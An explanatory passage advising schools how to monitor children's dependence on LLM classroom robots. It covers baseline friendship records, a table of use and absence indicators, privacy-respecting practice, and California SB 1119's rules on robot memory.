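Schools that adopt LLM robots could learn more than anyone will from these laws, because they see the same children for a year. Before the robot arrives, they would need to note whom each child spends breaks with. Otherwise nobody could tell later whether the robot had taken the place of friends.

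| What to record | How | What deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Use by each child | Minutes per week, with timetabled and chosen use kept apart | Chosen use that keeps rising after the first month |
| Use outside lessons | Breaks and after school, plus a question to parents about chatbots at home | A child who regularly picks the robot over an activity he or she used to enjoy |
| Reactions to absence | Teachers' notes after holidays, repairs and days without the robot | Distress that lasts for days, or refusing other comfort |
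| Company | Whom the child sits and plays with, once a term | Fewer contacts than before the robot came |

Separating timetabled from chosen use matters most in the first row, because a child can complete every scheduled activity and still find it a chore. The class average is suitable for the annual report, but a teacher looking for dependence should read the list of individual children, starting at the top.

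None of these signs is reason enough to worry on its own. The girl who kept asking Robovie for more science quizzes would have topped her school's list, but there was no reason to worry about her. There would have been if she had also stopped playing with her friends and still been upset a week after the robot left. Holidays and breakdowns show how a child reacts to a robot's absence without anyone deliberately taking it away, as Khan and Blagrove recommend.

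Schools can do this without reading conversations. Minutes of use and a teacher's short notes are enough, and a child who discovers that staff read the transcripts may confide in something else. The robot does have to identify each child. The coffee robot at RoboCafé often failed to identify the person it was talking to, so having pupils tap a card would be safer than relying on the robot to recognise them.

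Californian schools should also check whether SB 1119 applies to them. It exempts universities that offer a companion chatbot only for education, but has no such exemption for schools. If a classroom robot counts as a companion chatbot, and the school or its supplier counts as the operator, only a parent, not a teacher, could switch on the robot's memory of a ten-year-old's conversations.
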